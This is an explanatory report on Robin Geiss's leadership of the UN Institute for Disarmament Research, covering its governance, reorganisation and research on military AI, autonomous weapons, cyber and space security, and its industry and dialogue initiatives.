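# Robin Geiss's Directorship of UNIDIR and Its Work on AI and Emerging Technologies

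## What is UNIDIR, and what did Robin Geiss inherit in 2021?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is the UN's think tank on disarmament, arms control and international security. Its researchers work from the Palais des Nations in Geneva and study weapons from small arms to nuclear missiles, security in outer space, cyber operations between states, and AI in the military domain, which means any military use of artificial intelligence, from logistics and intelligence to decision support and weapons. UNIDIR publishes reports, holds conferences, trains diplomats and advises governments, but it doesn't negotiate treaties and has no power over states. Robin Geiss (Geiß in German), a German international lawyer, has directed the institute since April 2021.

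### An autonomous institute inside the UN

The idea for UNIDIR came from Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then President of France. In 1978 he told a special session of the UN General Assembly that every country should have equal access to expertise on disarmament, according to UNIDIR's fortieth-anniversary history. Small states sit in the same talks as the nuclear powers, usually with far fewer specialists. The Assembly set up the institute in 1980 within the UN Institute for Training and Research and made it autonomous two years later, according to a United Nations summary of its activities. On 17 December 1984 the Assembly adopted the institute's statute in the resolution *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984), by 141 votes to one with three abstentions.

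UNIDIR is autonomous in that its statute bars the Director and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other authority outside the UN. They are still UN officials. The Secretary-General appoints the Director after consulting the Board of Trustees, and the Director runs the institute under the Board's general directives.

UNIDIR's trustees also make up the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, the outside experts who advise the Secretary-General on disarmament. UNIDIR has listed members including Rose Gottemoeller of Stanford University, Anton Khlopkov, who heads a research centre in Moscow, and Zhihua Dong, a Chinese diplomat. As trustees, they review the institute's yearly work plan and budget. Geiss sits on the Advisory Board ex officio.

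UNIDIR's independence has come into question twice. In 2012 and 2013, member states strongly supported its autonomy in response to a proposal to merge the UN's research and training bodies (United Nations, 2015). A second proposal, made by the Secretary-General in September 2025 and still pending, would consolidate UNIDIR into the Office for Disarmament Affairs, a department of the UN Secretariat. He promised to respect the institute's research independence. The proposal is part of the UN80 Initiative, his programme of reform and cost-cutting.

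The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) describes the trustees' discussions. In January 2026 they welcomed closer alignment between the two bodies but insisted on the autonomy that the statute guarantees. By June, Geiss and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, had proposed a plan that seems milder than a merger. It calls for coordinated planning, more efficient operational support and stronger communications, with a "more integrated model" from 2028, all within the existing statute. The Board endorsed the plan, but how far the integration will go remains open.

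Within these limits a Director has considerable freedom. The statute allows him to draft the work programme and budget, hire and direct staff, accept voluntary contributions, and make arrangements with governments and with public or private agencies. Fundraising is especially important because the UN's regular budget pays for little beyond the Director and one senior administrator, while donors pay for the research. To start a new line of work, a Director has to find a funder and persuade the Board, which approves the programme and budget.

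### The forums it serves

States negotiate in other bodies, which UNIDIR's researchers brief, advise and sometimes draft for. In the largest, the General Assembly's First Committee, all member states debate and vote on resolutions about disarmament and international security. Another is the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva with 65 members.

A dedicated Group of Governmental Experts meets in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects.

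The UN calls cyber security between states ICT security, after information and communications technology. In 2020 and early 2021, before Geiss arrived, a small group of governmental experts worked on it alongside an open-ended working group, which any member state could join. Another open-ended group ran from 2021 to 2025. Similar working groups have covered norms of responsible behaviour in space and preventing an arms race in orbit.

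UNIDIR was most closely involved in negotiations in the two older cyber groups, where its staff advised both chairs, compiled the positions of national delegations and prepared draft texts. Both groups reached consensus in 2021. In the Director's report on that year (United Nations, 2022), UNIDIR called its own part "pivotal" and added that both chairs had highlighted it. UNIDIR's account of its own influence deserves some caution. Preparing drafts clearly gave it a hand in what delegates discussed, but the states still had to agree to every word. This success owed little to Geiss, since UNIDIR had supported both groups throughout 2020 and its staff advised the chairs at meetings in February 2021, two months before he took office.

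### A lawyer of war and new technology

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced Geiss's appointment on 5 February 2021. Geiss succeeded Renata Dwan of Ireland, who had led UNIDIR since 2018. Some accounts wrongly date the start of his term to 2020.

The United Nations' *Robin Geiss*, the profile that accompanied the announcement, says he had worked in peace and security for close to twenty years, with a focus on the effects of new technologies. He had twice been a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, in 2004–2005 and from 2007 to 2010. That experience is directly relevant to the job because the Red Cross is the traditional guardian of international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, and much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether their users can comply with those rules.

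Geiss then moved into academia, holding a chair in public international and European law at Potsdam from 2011 to 2013 and directing a research project at the Freie Universität Berlin until 2017. When he was appointed to lead UNIDIR, he was Director of the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security and held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy, a school for the law of war and human rights. His research covered the law of autonomous weapons and cyber operations. UNIDIR's biography, *Robin Geiss*, lists him as editor of the *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*.

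In geneve-int.ch's *The Interview* from September 2021, Geiss described his role as a kind of "chief innovator" and said he wanted UNIDIR to become more agile and have more impact. He described the institute as a meeting point for the UN system, policymakers and the private sector, and said it was exploring partnerships with companies, especially in space and new technology. He also mentioned foresight projects and online portals on cyber and space security.

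The head of almost any institute might have voiced some of these general aims on taking office, but the interest in companies is more specific. When Geiss listed UNIDIR's recent achievements, he went back eighteen months, to well before his own arrival.

### What Dwan left behind

Geiss took over an institute that was already growing quickly. In the 2020 anniversary publication, Dwan wrote that over three years UNIDIR had doubled its team, tripled its publications and set up new interdisciplinary programmes.

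Its work on technology was well established too. The Director's report on 2020, which the United Nations (2021) published, describes a Security and Technology Programme with three lines of research: stability in cyberspace, AI and autonomy in weapons and other military uses, and the security effects of new science. On AI, the programme published three major reports that year:

- One dealt with the "black box" problem: users of some AI systems cannot see why a system produces a given result, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.
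- Another examined swarm robotics, in which many machines coordinate with one another.
- The third asked how arms control might adapt to military uses of AI outside weapon systems.

In the same year UNIDIR started a series of regional tabletop exercises, in which participants work through scenarios together (online during the pandemic), to explore what human control over the use of force should involve. UNIDIR held five of them in Geiss's first year, with 200 experts from more than 80 countries. The report on Dwan's project therefore came out during Geiss's directorship.

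Several tools and events that people now associate with UNIDIR also predate Geiss, including the Cyber Policy Portal, an online map of states' cyber policies, and the annual conferences on cyber stability and outer space. UNIDIR had held its yearly Innovations Dialogue, on technology and security, since 2019, following a request from the General Assembly.

Much of the reorganisation of 2021 was also on the calendar already:

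- **Liaison office in New York.** Dwan had promised one in 2020, and it opened in 2021.
- **Larger UN grant.** The Board had recommended an increase for years. The General Assembly invited a proposal in 2020 and approved the money in December 2021.
- **Staffing.** The Secretary-General had recommended in 2018 that programme heads hold UN appointments and supervise expert consultants. UNIDIR completed the switch in early 2021.

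It is harder to tell whether reviving the post of Deputy Director was Geiss's idea or Dwan's. UNIDIR filled the post in October 2021, but the plan was already in a report dated July 2021, three months after Geiss took over. The post is now being kept vacant to save money, according to the Director's report on 2025 (United Nations, 2026). The original New York liaison post has been vacant since mid-2023, and a temporary, more junior officer is covering its duties in 2026.

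UNIDIR's stated priorities also carried over. Its 2021 programme, which the Board approved while Dwan was Director, had three cross-cutting aims: to strengthen multilateral disarmament, including on new technologies, to reduce the harm that arms do to civilians, and to engage more regions of the world. The 2022 programme, the first the Board approved under Geiss, had the same three aims in almost the same words.

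### New programmes and two strategies

The research programmes did change. The annual reports give the following picture.

| 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional arms | Conventional arms and ammunition | Conventional arms and ammunition |
| Weapons of mass destruction and other strategic weapons, including space | Weapons of mass destruction and other strategic weapons | Weapons of mass destruction |
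| (no separate programme) | Space security | Space security |
| Security and technology | Security and technology | Security and technology |
| Gender and disarmament | Gender and disarmament | Integrated approaches |

The main addition is space, which was one of five lines of work within the weapons of mass destruction programme under Dwan and had become a separate programme by the end of 2021. The separation may have come late in the year, since two space reports from that November and December are still listed under weapons of mass destruction in the list of publications.

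The change fits what Geiss said he wanted. In 2021 UNIDIR also held its first dialogue with the space industry, and he was talking publicly about partnerships in that field. But the annual reports do not credit anyone with the decision, and demand for the work predated his directorship. The report on 2020 already described space research as increasingly sought after, and the trustees had called space UNIDIR's "primary task" in 1986. The safest interpretation is that Geiss separated out work that had already grown too large for its previous place in the institute.

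His first full strategy was the research agenda for 2022–2025, which UNIDIR drew up during 2021. The institute would have needed a new plan under any Director, because most of its first multi-year funding agreements ended that year and it had to show donors something for the next four. A Director could have more influence over the plan's content. The agenda emphasized broader expertise, education and long-term research. The Director's report in the United Nations (2023) series describes two new ventures that reflected the last two priorities by 2022, the UNIDIR Academy for training and the Futures Lab for research on longer-term risks.

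At their June 2021 meeting, the trustees also urged UNIDIR to strengthen its training and to consider building a foresight capacity. Geiss had been in office for two months and may well have encouraged the request, but on the public record the trustees asked first and he then built the two units.

In 2022 UNIDIR took on a large project on how people leave armed groups, alongside its existing project on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. By 2025 "integrated approaches" had replaced "gender and disarmament" in its list of programmes. Research on women, peace and security continues under the new heading, together with work for young people.

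The *Strategic Framework 2026–2030* reflects Geiss's leadership more clearly, since UNIDIR prepared it after he had led the institute through a complete planning cycle. UNIDIR presented it in November 2025, for the institute's forty-fifth anniversary, as a response to rising nuclear danger, geopolitical tension and technological disruption (UNIDIR, 2025). It groups the institute's work into three "areas of excellence": arms control and disarmament, conflict prevention, and the governance of emerging technologies. In the third area, UNIDIR commits to reducing the risks of new technology, widening its benefits, and turning technical developments into advice that policymakers can use.

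On paper, this gives technology a larger role. In 2020 it was the subject of one programme in four, and it now defines a third of the institute's declared purpose. The five research programmes did not change, however, and UNIDIR left their detailed agendas to be written in the first half of 2026. The trustees reaffirmed their support for the framework that June. The section on funding echoes the 2021 interview, as UNIDIR now counts "selected industry partners" among the contributors it hopes to attract.

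## What has UNIDIR found on military AI, cyber and space security?

In July 2025 six UNIDIR researchers published a study that pulls together the institute's work on AI in the military domain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) describes how armed forces could use AI, what could go wrong, and what governments should do about it. The lead author, Giacomo Persi Paoli, heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. Geiss is not an author. The researchers wrote in a personal capacity, so their views are not necessarily UNIDIR's.

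### Why the debate widened beyond weapons

For about a decade, UN diplomats discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons, which left out most of what armed forces do with it. For example, an AI system might sort through drone footage and suggest targets to an officer, who then decides whether to attack. This counts as decision support because a person makes the final choice, but that choice may depend heavily on what the software shows. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces used one such system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026.

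Governments first took up the wider subject outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (resolution 79/239), by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions. The resolution covers AI in weapons and in systems that support military operations, from early design to decommissioning. It asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views, particularly on uses other than autonomous weapons.

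UNIDIR had worked on the wider subject since at least its 2020 report on arms control, and in 2023 Sarah Grand-Clément wrote another report on uses of AI beyond weapons. But Persi Paoli and his co-authors give much of the credit for the change to the summits and to a US-sponsored political declaration. The resolution thanks UN bodies in general and does not name UNIDIR.

### Uses and risks

The study sorts the military uses of AI into six areas.

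| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Command and control | Suggesting plans within limits that a commander sets, such as how much harm to civilians to tolerate |
| Information and intelligence | Finding patterns in satellite images and communications traffic |
| Advanced autonomy | Drones that keep working after losing contact with their operators |
| Logistics | Predicting when equipment will need repair |
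| Training and simulation | Generating realistic opponents for war games |
| Administration | Recruitment, procurement and remote medical support |

AI might also help commanders obey international humanitarian law, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage. Software could use a bomb's blast radius, the population density and the time of day to recommend a different target or time.

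That depends on good data, which armed forces often lack. A system whose training data leaves out places where civilians commonly carry guns may treat armed civilians there as threats. If most of the fighters in its data are men, it may misclassify a civilian man as a fighter. The "black box" problem makes such errors hard to diagnose. A system that performs well in a desert also may not perform well in snow.

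Other risks concern international security. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals may deploy systems before testing them properly. Armed groups can adapt commercial or open-source tools, and anyone can use AI to flood a conflict with false information. It may also be unclear who should be held responsible if software misclassifies a building and soldiers then attack it unlawfully.

All of these risks are plausible, but the study does not estimate how likely or serious each one is. It would therefore give a defence ministry with a limited budget little help in deciding which to deal with first.

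### How AI could speed up a crisis

A main concern in the study is that a conflict could escalate before anyone has time to stop it. Suppose two hostile states both use AI decision support to watch their shared border. This scenario is invented, but the researchers describe the weaknesses it involves.

1. The first state moves troops for an exercise. The second state's system has few such exercises in its training data, and it flags the movement as preparation for an attack.
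2. Within seconds the system offers the commander several options, including moving missiles forward. The commander cannot check how it reached its assessment and fears that waiting would give the other side an advantage.
3. The commander accepts the suggestion. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without question, makes this more likely.
4. The first state's system detects the missiles, and its own commander faces the same choice with even less time.

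Even though a person approves every move and no machine fires a weapon, each round of moves leaves less time for a phone call that might clear up the misunderstanding.

In an even faster version, automated systems would react to each other in microseconds, with no person involved. Some analysts call this a "flash war". Persi Paoli and colleagues consider this plausible, and increasingly so as AI agents develop, but they cite no case of it happening. Their source is a 2023 UNIDIR report by Ioana Puscas, who is also one of the six authors.

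The UN Secretary-General summarised states' views in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). Several states feared that faster decisions would lead to miscalculation, while others suggested that better information could help to calm a crisis. Both could be true, depending largely on whether commanders use the time they save to think or to act sooner.

### What the road map asks of states

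The study ends with ten recommendations. The first is for a UN process on AI in the military domain, where states could agree on core principles and later turn them into voluntary norms. States could also notify one another of some exercises that involve AI, which might have prevented the misunderstanding in the border scenario. They could report accidents and near misses too, so that others can learn from them. The next two are for talks within and between regions.

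The other seven are for national governments and their armed forces:

- adopt a national strategy for AI in defence
- set up bodies to review AI projects, including their legality
- keep records, investigate accidents and hold commanders responsible for the AI systems under their command
- improve the quality and security of data
- manage risks throughout a system's life, including its retirement
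- train personnel in what AI can and cannot do
- update military doctrine and rules of engagement

The programme is cautious. It leaves room for binding treaties on particular uses but doesn't propose a ban. States could carry out most of it without waiting for the UN, which is probably its main practical strength.

The international part is harder, even though it relies on voluntary measures. In their replies to the Secretary-General, several states opposed the idea of norms for "responsible" military AI because there is no consensus on it. Some states also opposed starting a new UN process at this stage.

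### The evidence behind the study

The researchers call their road map "evidence-based" and draw mostly on UNIDIR's own earlier work. Their reference list has 18 UNIDIR publications and one outside publication, which two of the researchers wrote for a Canadian institute. They use consultations, expert meetings and policy research, and report no new tests of military systems. Their evidence on bias comes partly from civilian AI. This is a reasonable way to write a policy paper, but the study is better evidence of what worries the experts and officials UNIDIR consulted than of how military AI performs.

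The 2024 regional consultations for REAIM, held in Chile, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Türkiye, are an important part of this evidence. Yasmin Afina summarised the results in a UNIDIR report that year. One finding was that countries disagree about what "military" covers. In some, soldiers also police the streets, guard borders, fight organised crime and deliver aid after disasters, while others limit their forces largely to defence and combat abroad.

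If a future agreement applied only in armed conflict, it would not cover an army's use of AI to watch a border or help the police in peacetime. The July 2025 study therefore sorts military operations into four groups: armed conflict, other operations that require force, support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. The study argues that international rules should allow for these differences instead of imposing one definition.

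A second round followed in 2025 in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, ahead of the February 2026 REAIM summit. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists these regions but does not describe what participants said. The regional differences in the July study come from the 2024 round.

### Have states used the AI research?

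After the Secretary-General asked states for their views under resolution 79/239, Persi Paoli and Afina wrote a UNIDIR briefing note to support them in the consultation. UNIDIR also submitted its own reply, dated 11 April 2025, which the UN printed in an annex to the Secretary-General's report. The reply is almost identical to the summary of the July study.

In that report, the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process on military AI, which was also UNIDIR's first recommendation. Several states had asked for the same thing, so the recommendation may not reflect UNIDIR's influence. The report's clearest evidence that states used UNIDIR's work is that they mentioned taking part in activities run by UNIDIR and the Office for Disarmament Affairs.

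In December 2025 the General Assembly agreed, by 167 votes to five, to only three days of informal talks. The United States, which had backed the 2024 resolution, voted against, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States objected to what it saw as a first step towards global governance.

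UNIDIR researchers had a visible part in the talks in Geneva in June 2026. The agenda from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists Afina as a speaker on current trends and Persi Paoli as the only speaker introducing the session on proposals for new norms. The agenda is good evidence that the organisers valued their expertise, but not that governments accepted their recommendations.

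Klare reports that participants reached no consensus on what to do. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States stayed away. Most participants agreed that more consultations would be useful. In July, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggested that the talks could lead to a more permanent forum but warned that the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult. UNIDIR's first recommendation is therefore only partly fulfilled, because states have begun to discuss the subject at the UN but have no standing process for it.

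### Autonomous weapons

In 2025 UNIDIR also published a background paper by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska on the views of states, scholars and other experts about how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The July study draws on this paper to describe three disagreements.

The most basic disagreement among states is whether existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Some believe it is, provided that armed forces take proper steps to comply. Others argue that the weapons' speed and independence raise problems that need new rules. For example, the law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it is not obvious how a commander can ensure this when the weapon selects the target later, in circumstances that may have changed.

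Many states say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. But lawyers dispute whether existing law requires this, and there is no agreement on how much control would be meaningful. Some prefer the terms "human judgement" or "human oversight". In the Secretary-General's 2025 report, many states stressed human control and responsibility, while others considered terms such as "meaningful human control" too poorly defined.

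The third disagreement is about legal reviews of AI weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, states party to the protocol must check whether a new weapon would be illegal to use. For an AI weapon, lawyers have to examine the algorithm and its data as well as the hardware, with few precedents to guide them. If the weapon continues to learn after deployment, they may have to repeat the review.

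Afina wrote a companion paper on regional views of the same law. It is relevant to states' duty to investigate suspected war crimes. If a system leaves no usable record of how it selected a target, investigators may be unable to tell what went wrong. Good records could therefore be necessary for obeying the law, as well as useful to engineers.

UNIDIR reports that it has supported the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but many of the issues its researchers described remain unsettled. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 governments agreed to develop regulations by 2028 but did not firmly commit to restricting the weapons, and that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

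UNIDIR claims a more direct effect on the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which states report their arms transfers. It was technical adviser to the experts who review the Register, and it says its research on small, armed, uncrewed vessels led to a proposal to widen the Register's scope. Such vessels are not necessarily autonomous, since a person may steer them remotely, and the proposal alone does not change the Register. The claim is still much more specific than most that UNIDIR makes about its influence.

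### Cyber security

UNIDIR's cyber research overlaps with its work on AI. In a 2024 report, Persi Paoli and Samuele Dominioni looked at how each field affects the other. AI can help defenders to monitor their networks and recover from attacks, but it also strengthens the attackers. And AI systems are themselves targets. Puscas's 2023 report groups the attacks on them by purpose:

- **Making the system perform worse.** An attacker can corrupt its training data, feed it misleading inputs or overload it with requests.
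- **Obtaining private data.** Some attacks recover information from the model or reveal whether a particular record was in its training data.
- **Copying the model.** By sending it many queries, an attacker can build a duplicate.

The first group is probably the most immediately dangerous for a military user, because an enemy could make the software misidentify a target without touching the weapon.

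In 2025 UNIDIR also developed a framework for analysing ICT activities, meaning what people do on or to computer networks. It tested the framework at that year's Cyber Stability Conference, in a simulated incident that worsened and spread across a region. Damage can spread this way because networks and services depend on one another, so a power failure in one country might stop a port its neighbours rely on. According to UNIDIR, participants used the exercise to explore these connections and look for ways to limit the damage. In its annual report, UNIDIR describes the exercise only in outline and does not mention any government that has since adopted the framework.

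UNIDIR also helped run an exercise for a new UN directory of points of contact, the officials whom other governments can reach about a cyber incident. If an attack seems to come from a neighbour's network, the victim needs to know whom to call before it accuses the neighbour or retaliates. The directory is of little use if nobody answers or if the person who answers doesn't know what to do.

The chair of the UN working group on ICT security organised the directory's first simulation, which UNIDIR helped to design and run. More than 130 points of contact took part, from some 80 states, or about two-fifths of the UN's members. UNIDIR later held an event on how to get more states involved.

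A UN working group used UNIDIR's expertise directly, although the description of the institute's role comes from UNIDIR itself. The group's chair told the First Committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, according to a UN transcript. The consensus was a diplomatic success, but it doesn't show how much UNIDIR contributed.

### Space security

UNIDIR describes the formal talks on space security as close to an impasse. In 2025 states were paying more attention to interceptor technologies and worrying that someone might place nuclear weapons in orbit. UNIDIR has responded by supporting the formal talks and organising informal discussions on subjects such as security on the Moon.

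UNIDIR maintains two online tools on space security. The Space Security Portal is meant to make space governance more transparent and help more countries take part in it. The Lexicon for Outer Space Security explains technologies and terms to give diplomats a common understanding of them. Shared definitions matter because many space technologies have both peaceful and hostile uses. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it could also damage it, so two delegations may use the word "weapon" for different things.

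The two tools can remove some avoidable misunderstandings and give smaller delegations information that larger ones already have, which could save time if serious negotiations resume. They cannot break a political deadlock, because they will not persuade a government that opposes a treaty.

UNIDIR reports that the two sites had more than 30,000 visits in 2025. It also reports that it supported the UN working group on preventing an arms race in space, as well as discussions in the Conference on Disarmament and the First Committee. These reports cover activity and interest, not changes in what states have agreed.

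### The policy portals and the Watchtower

The Cyber Policy Portal now has a counterpart for AI, the AI Policy Portal, and both are available in several languages. An official drafting a national strategy can use them to see what other governments have done. Together they had more than 60,000 views from over 55,000 users in 2025. That is little more than one view per user, so most visitors probably looked something up and left. That may be enough for a reference site, but the figures don't show that the portals "boosted trust" between states, as UNIDIR claims.

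The newest of these projects, the Science and Technology Watchtower, works across UNIDIR's research programmes and is meant to give early warning of technical developments that could affect international security. UNIDIR's report on 2025 describes it as recently launched and gives no example of a warning that a government has acted on.

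## How does Geiss want diplomats, technologists and industry to work together?

Geiss thinks that many people are working on rules for AI but rarely work together. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance*, an interview from June 2026, he said that different communities discuss the subject as a matter of arms control, human rights or development, and that their efforts run in parallel. He wants better coordination, more expertise and better-informed discussion, but he said the goal is "not a single, unified framework".

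This is a practical position for Geiss, whose institute can bring people together but cannot make rules. He had argued something similar in February at the REAIM summit in Spain, where he called for "coherence" now that UN talks on military AI are growing alongside the summits (UNIDIR, 2026).

### What Geiss expects states to agree on

At the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, Geiss warned that the world was in the middle of a "real-time experiment" with AI, according to UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025). The next year, he asked journalists in New York whether people were going to let machines target and kill human beings, according to UN News' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). But he doesn't oppose every military use of AI. He told the REAIM summit that, with proper governance, it could reduce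 harm to civilians by giving soldiers a clearer picture and showing them where they are uncertain.

He set out his view of what is politically possible in a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 30 June 2026. According to Yang, in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, an article in the South China Morning Post, Geiss called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate. He said, however, that countries broadly agree on three principles:

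- International humanitarian law applies to weapons that use AI.
- Humans must keep control over the use of force.
- AI should stay out of nuclear command and control.

The claim about humanitarian law is the safest, since governments that oppose new rules usually argue that the existing law is enough. States agree less about human control, because they still dispute what "control" means. On nuclear weapons, the best evidence is a November 2024 agreement on human control between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* describes. The agreement covers only two of the nuclear-armed states.

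States have been reluctant to sign even non-binding texts. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of about 80 states at the February REAIM summit signed its recommendations. According to Orlonskaya's *World Powers Failed to Agree on Control Over Military AI*, the United States and China were among those that refused.

Geiss is less pessimistic about a treaty on autonomous weapons than about a convention on all military AI, a much broader subject. The Secretary-General wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. At a Tokyo seminar in May 2025, Geiss called that date ambitious but justified by the pace of the technology, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Emerging Technology in International Peace and Security*. He had also argued for regulation as a professor. *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by the University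 of Glasgow, his former employer, credits his research with providing legal and ethical foundations for "meaningful human control".

### A moratorium on dangerous thresholds

At Tsinghua, Geiss also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. So far this is only an idea, but he said his wish would be for the United States and China to take up the issue.

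For a moratorium to work, scientists would first have to find thresholds that armies have not already crossed. It may be too late for one obvious candidate, a ban on drones that choose human targets by themselves. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, says that autonomous weapons are already reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. Armies would have to give up something they already use, which is harder than agreeing not to start. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions looks more promising, because Washington and Beijing have already accepted something close to it.

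Scientists could describe a threshold precisely, but whether crossing it is dangerous enough to justify stopping is a political judgement. A government that is ahead in some technology would want the threshold set above what it already has, while its rival would want it set lower.

Verifying compliance may be even harder. David Sully, who runs the London AI company Advai, used to work for the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. In UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, he pointed out that AI-guided weapons lack the forensic signatures of nuclear arms. Two drones could look identical even if only one needs a person to approve each attack. The difference may lie entirely in the software, which an army could change after the inspectors leave. Inspectors would probably need access to code, test results and records of use, which armed forces guard closely.

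It is also unclear whether China and the United States would consent to a moratorium. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, said at the Tsinghua event that the two countries should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. In September 2026 the United States proposed a mechanism for the two to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. This would be useful in a crisis, but it would not require either side to give up a weapon or delay a project, as a moratorium would.

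Chinese consent might also depend on trade. When diplomats at a 2025 UNIDIR conference were asked what single step would build trust between countries, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke of defining where national security begins in export controls on high technology. Geiss noted in Tokyo that some states think such controls damage the prospects for global governance. If so, talks could fail over computer chips even if scientists agreed on thresholds.

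### RAISE and the Global Conference

While governments disagree, UNIDIR brings specialists together in less formal settings. In March 2024 it launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) with Microsoft, at the Bellagio Center in Italy. Most participants came from industry and research, with a few government representatives. They reviewed how armed forces and security services were using AI and chose areas that needed guidance, according to UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024). RAISE met again that September.

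RAISE's main strength is its range of members. Yasmin Afina, the UNIDIR researcher who moderated a RAISE session in June 2025, said it included experts from China, Russia, the United States and Britain, as well as Namibia, Ecuador, Kenya and India. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) describes some of what they discuss. Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval commander, worried that an AI system might tell a commander under pressure what he wants to hear. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that developers should build legal requirements into a system from the start, because adding them at the end reduces them to a formality.

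At RAISE, a naval officer and a humanitarian adviser can talk without instructions from a foreign ministry, but they cannot commit any government to anything. The clearest result of RAISE is a set of six priority themes, which UNIDIR then used as the agenda for a much larger conference (UNIDIR, 2026).

That event was the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, held in Geneva on 27–28 March 2025. It was open to anyone and included panel discussions, short talks and a poster exhibition. Company executives spoke alongside ambassadors, and some were frank about their own industry. Sully said that AI systems "fail all the time". He added that developers may want their products to be fair, secure and robust, but have no road map for making them so.

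UNIDIR timed the conference before the deadline for states to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI. It held the second edition on 18–19 June 2026, straight after the UN's informal talks, which must have made it easier for visiting delegates to stay on. Between the two editions, it organised webinars and published policy notes. UNIDIR (2026) describes the conference as a channel for "substantive input" into official discussions, but does not identify any decision that resulted from it.

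Through its annual Women in AI Fellowship, UNIDIR brings women diplomats to Geneva and teaches them about the technology, the law and the policy options. This probably helps a small delegation more than another panel discussion would, because the diplomat brings what she learned back to her job.

### The framework for companies

UNIDIR's main project with industry is meant to solve a problem much like the missing road map Sully complained about. At the February 2026 REAIM summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, but in October Geiss was still presenting its development as a task for the months ahead.

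UNIDIR is planning a set of voluntary principles and practical guidelines that companies would follow while they design and develop military tools. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* explains that companies matter because their choices about design, data, testing and maintenance affect how reliable a system is and whom it might harm. It is impossible to judge how demanding the text will be until UNIDIR finishes it.

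UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors to the framework. Others have chosen to stay anonymous. UNIDIR states that contributing implies no endorsement and creates no binding commitment, so a company could help draft the guidelines and then ignore them.

Governments could still give the guidelines some force through procurement. UNIDIR wants the framework to show what responsible procurement looks like, and Drew has also suggested procurement as a way to enforce standards. For example, a defence ministry could refuse to buy a targeting system unless the contract requires the supplier to document its training data and report any faults it discovers later. This might be the framework's best chance of changing what companies do, but it depends on ministries being willing to turn down a product they want.

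### The Centre of Excellence

On 17 June 2026, UNIDIR gathered most of this work under a new Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The Centre now includes RAISE, the Global Conference, the industry framework and the AI Policy Portal. Its staff come largely from the Security and Technology Programme, so the Centre is partly a new name for existing work.

UNIDIR describes the Centre's work as three "pillars": knowledge (research and looking ahead to new risks), dialogue (bringing governments, companies, academics and civil society together) and action (training and practical guidance). Giacomo Persi Paoli listed the Centre's first research priorities as AI agents, security risks from cyber to biology, and proliferation. He also promised closer work with industry, guidance for national defence strategies and a lexicon of AI security.

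UNIDIR published some of this work quickly. *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), which it had drafted before the Centre opened, came out in October. In November it published *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), a study of the risks from AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision.

The lexicon is still in development. Geiss says people use words such as "autonomy", "safety" and "security" very differently, which makes it harder for them to trust one another. An engineer might call a drone autonomous because it can land by itself, while a diplomat might use the word only for one that chooses its own targets.

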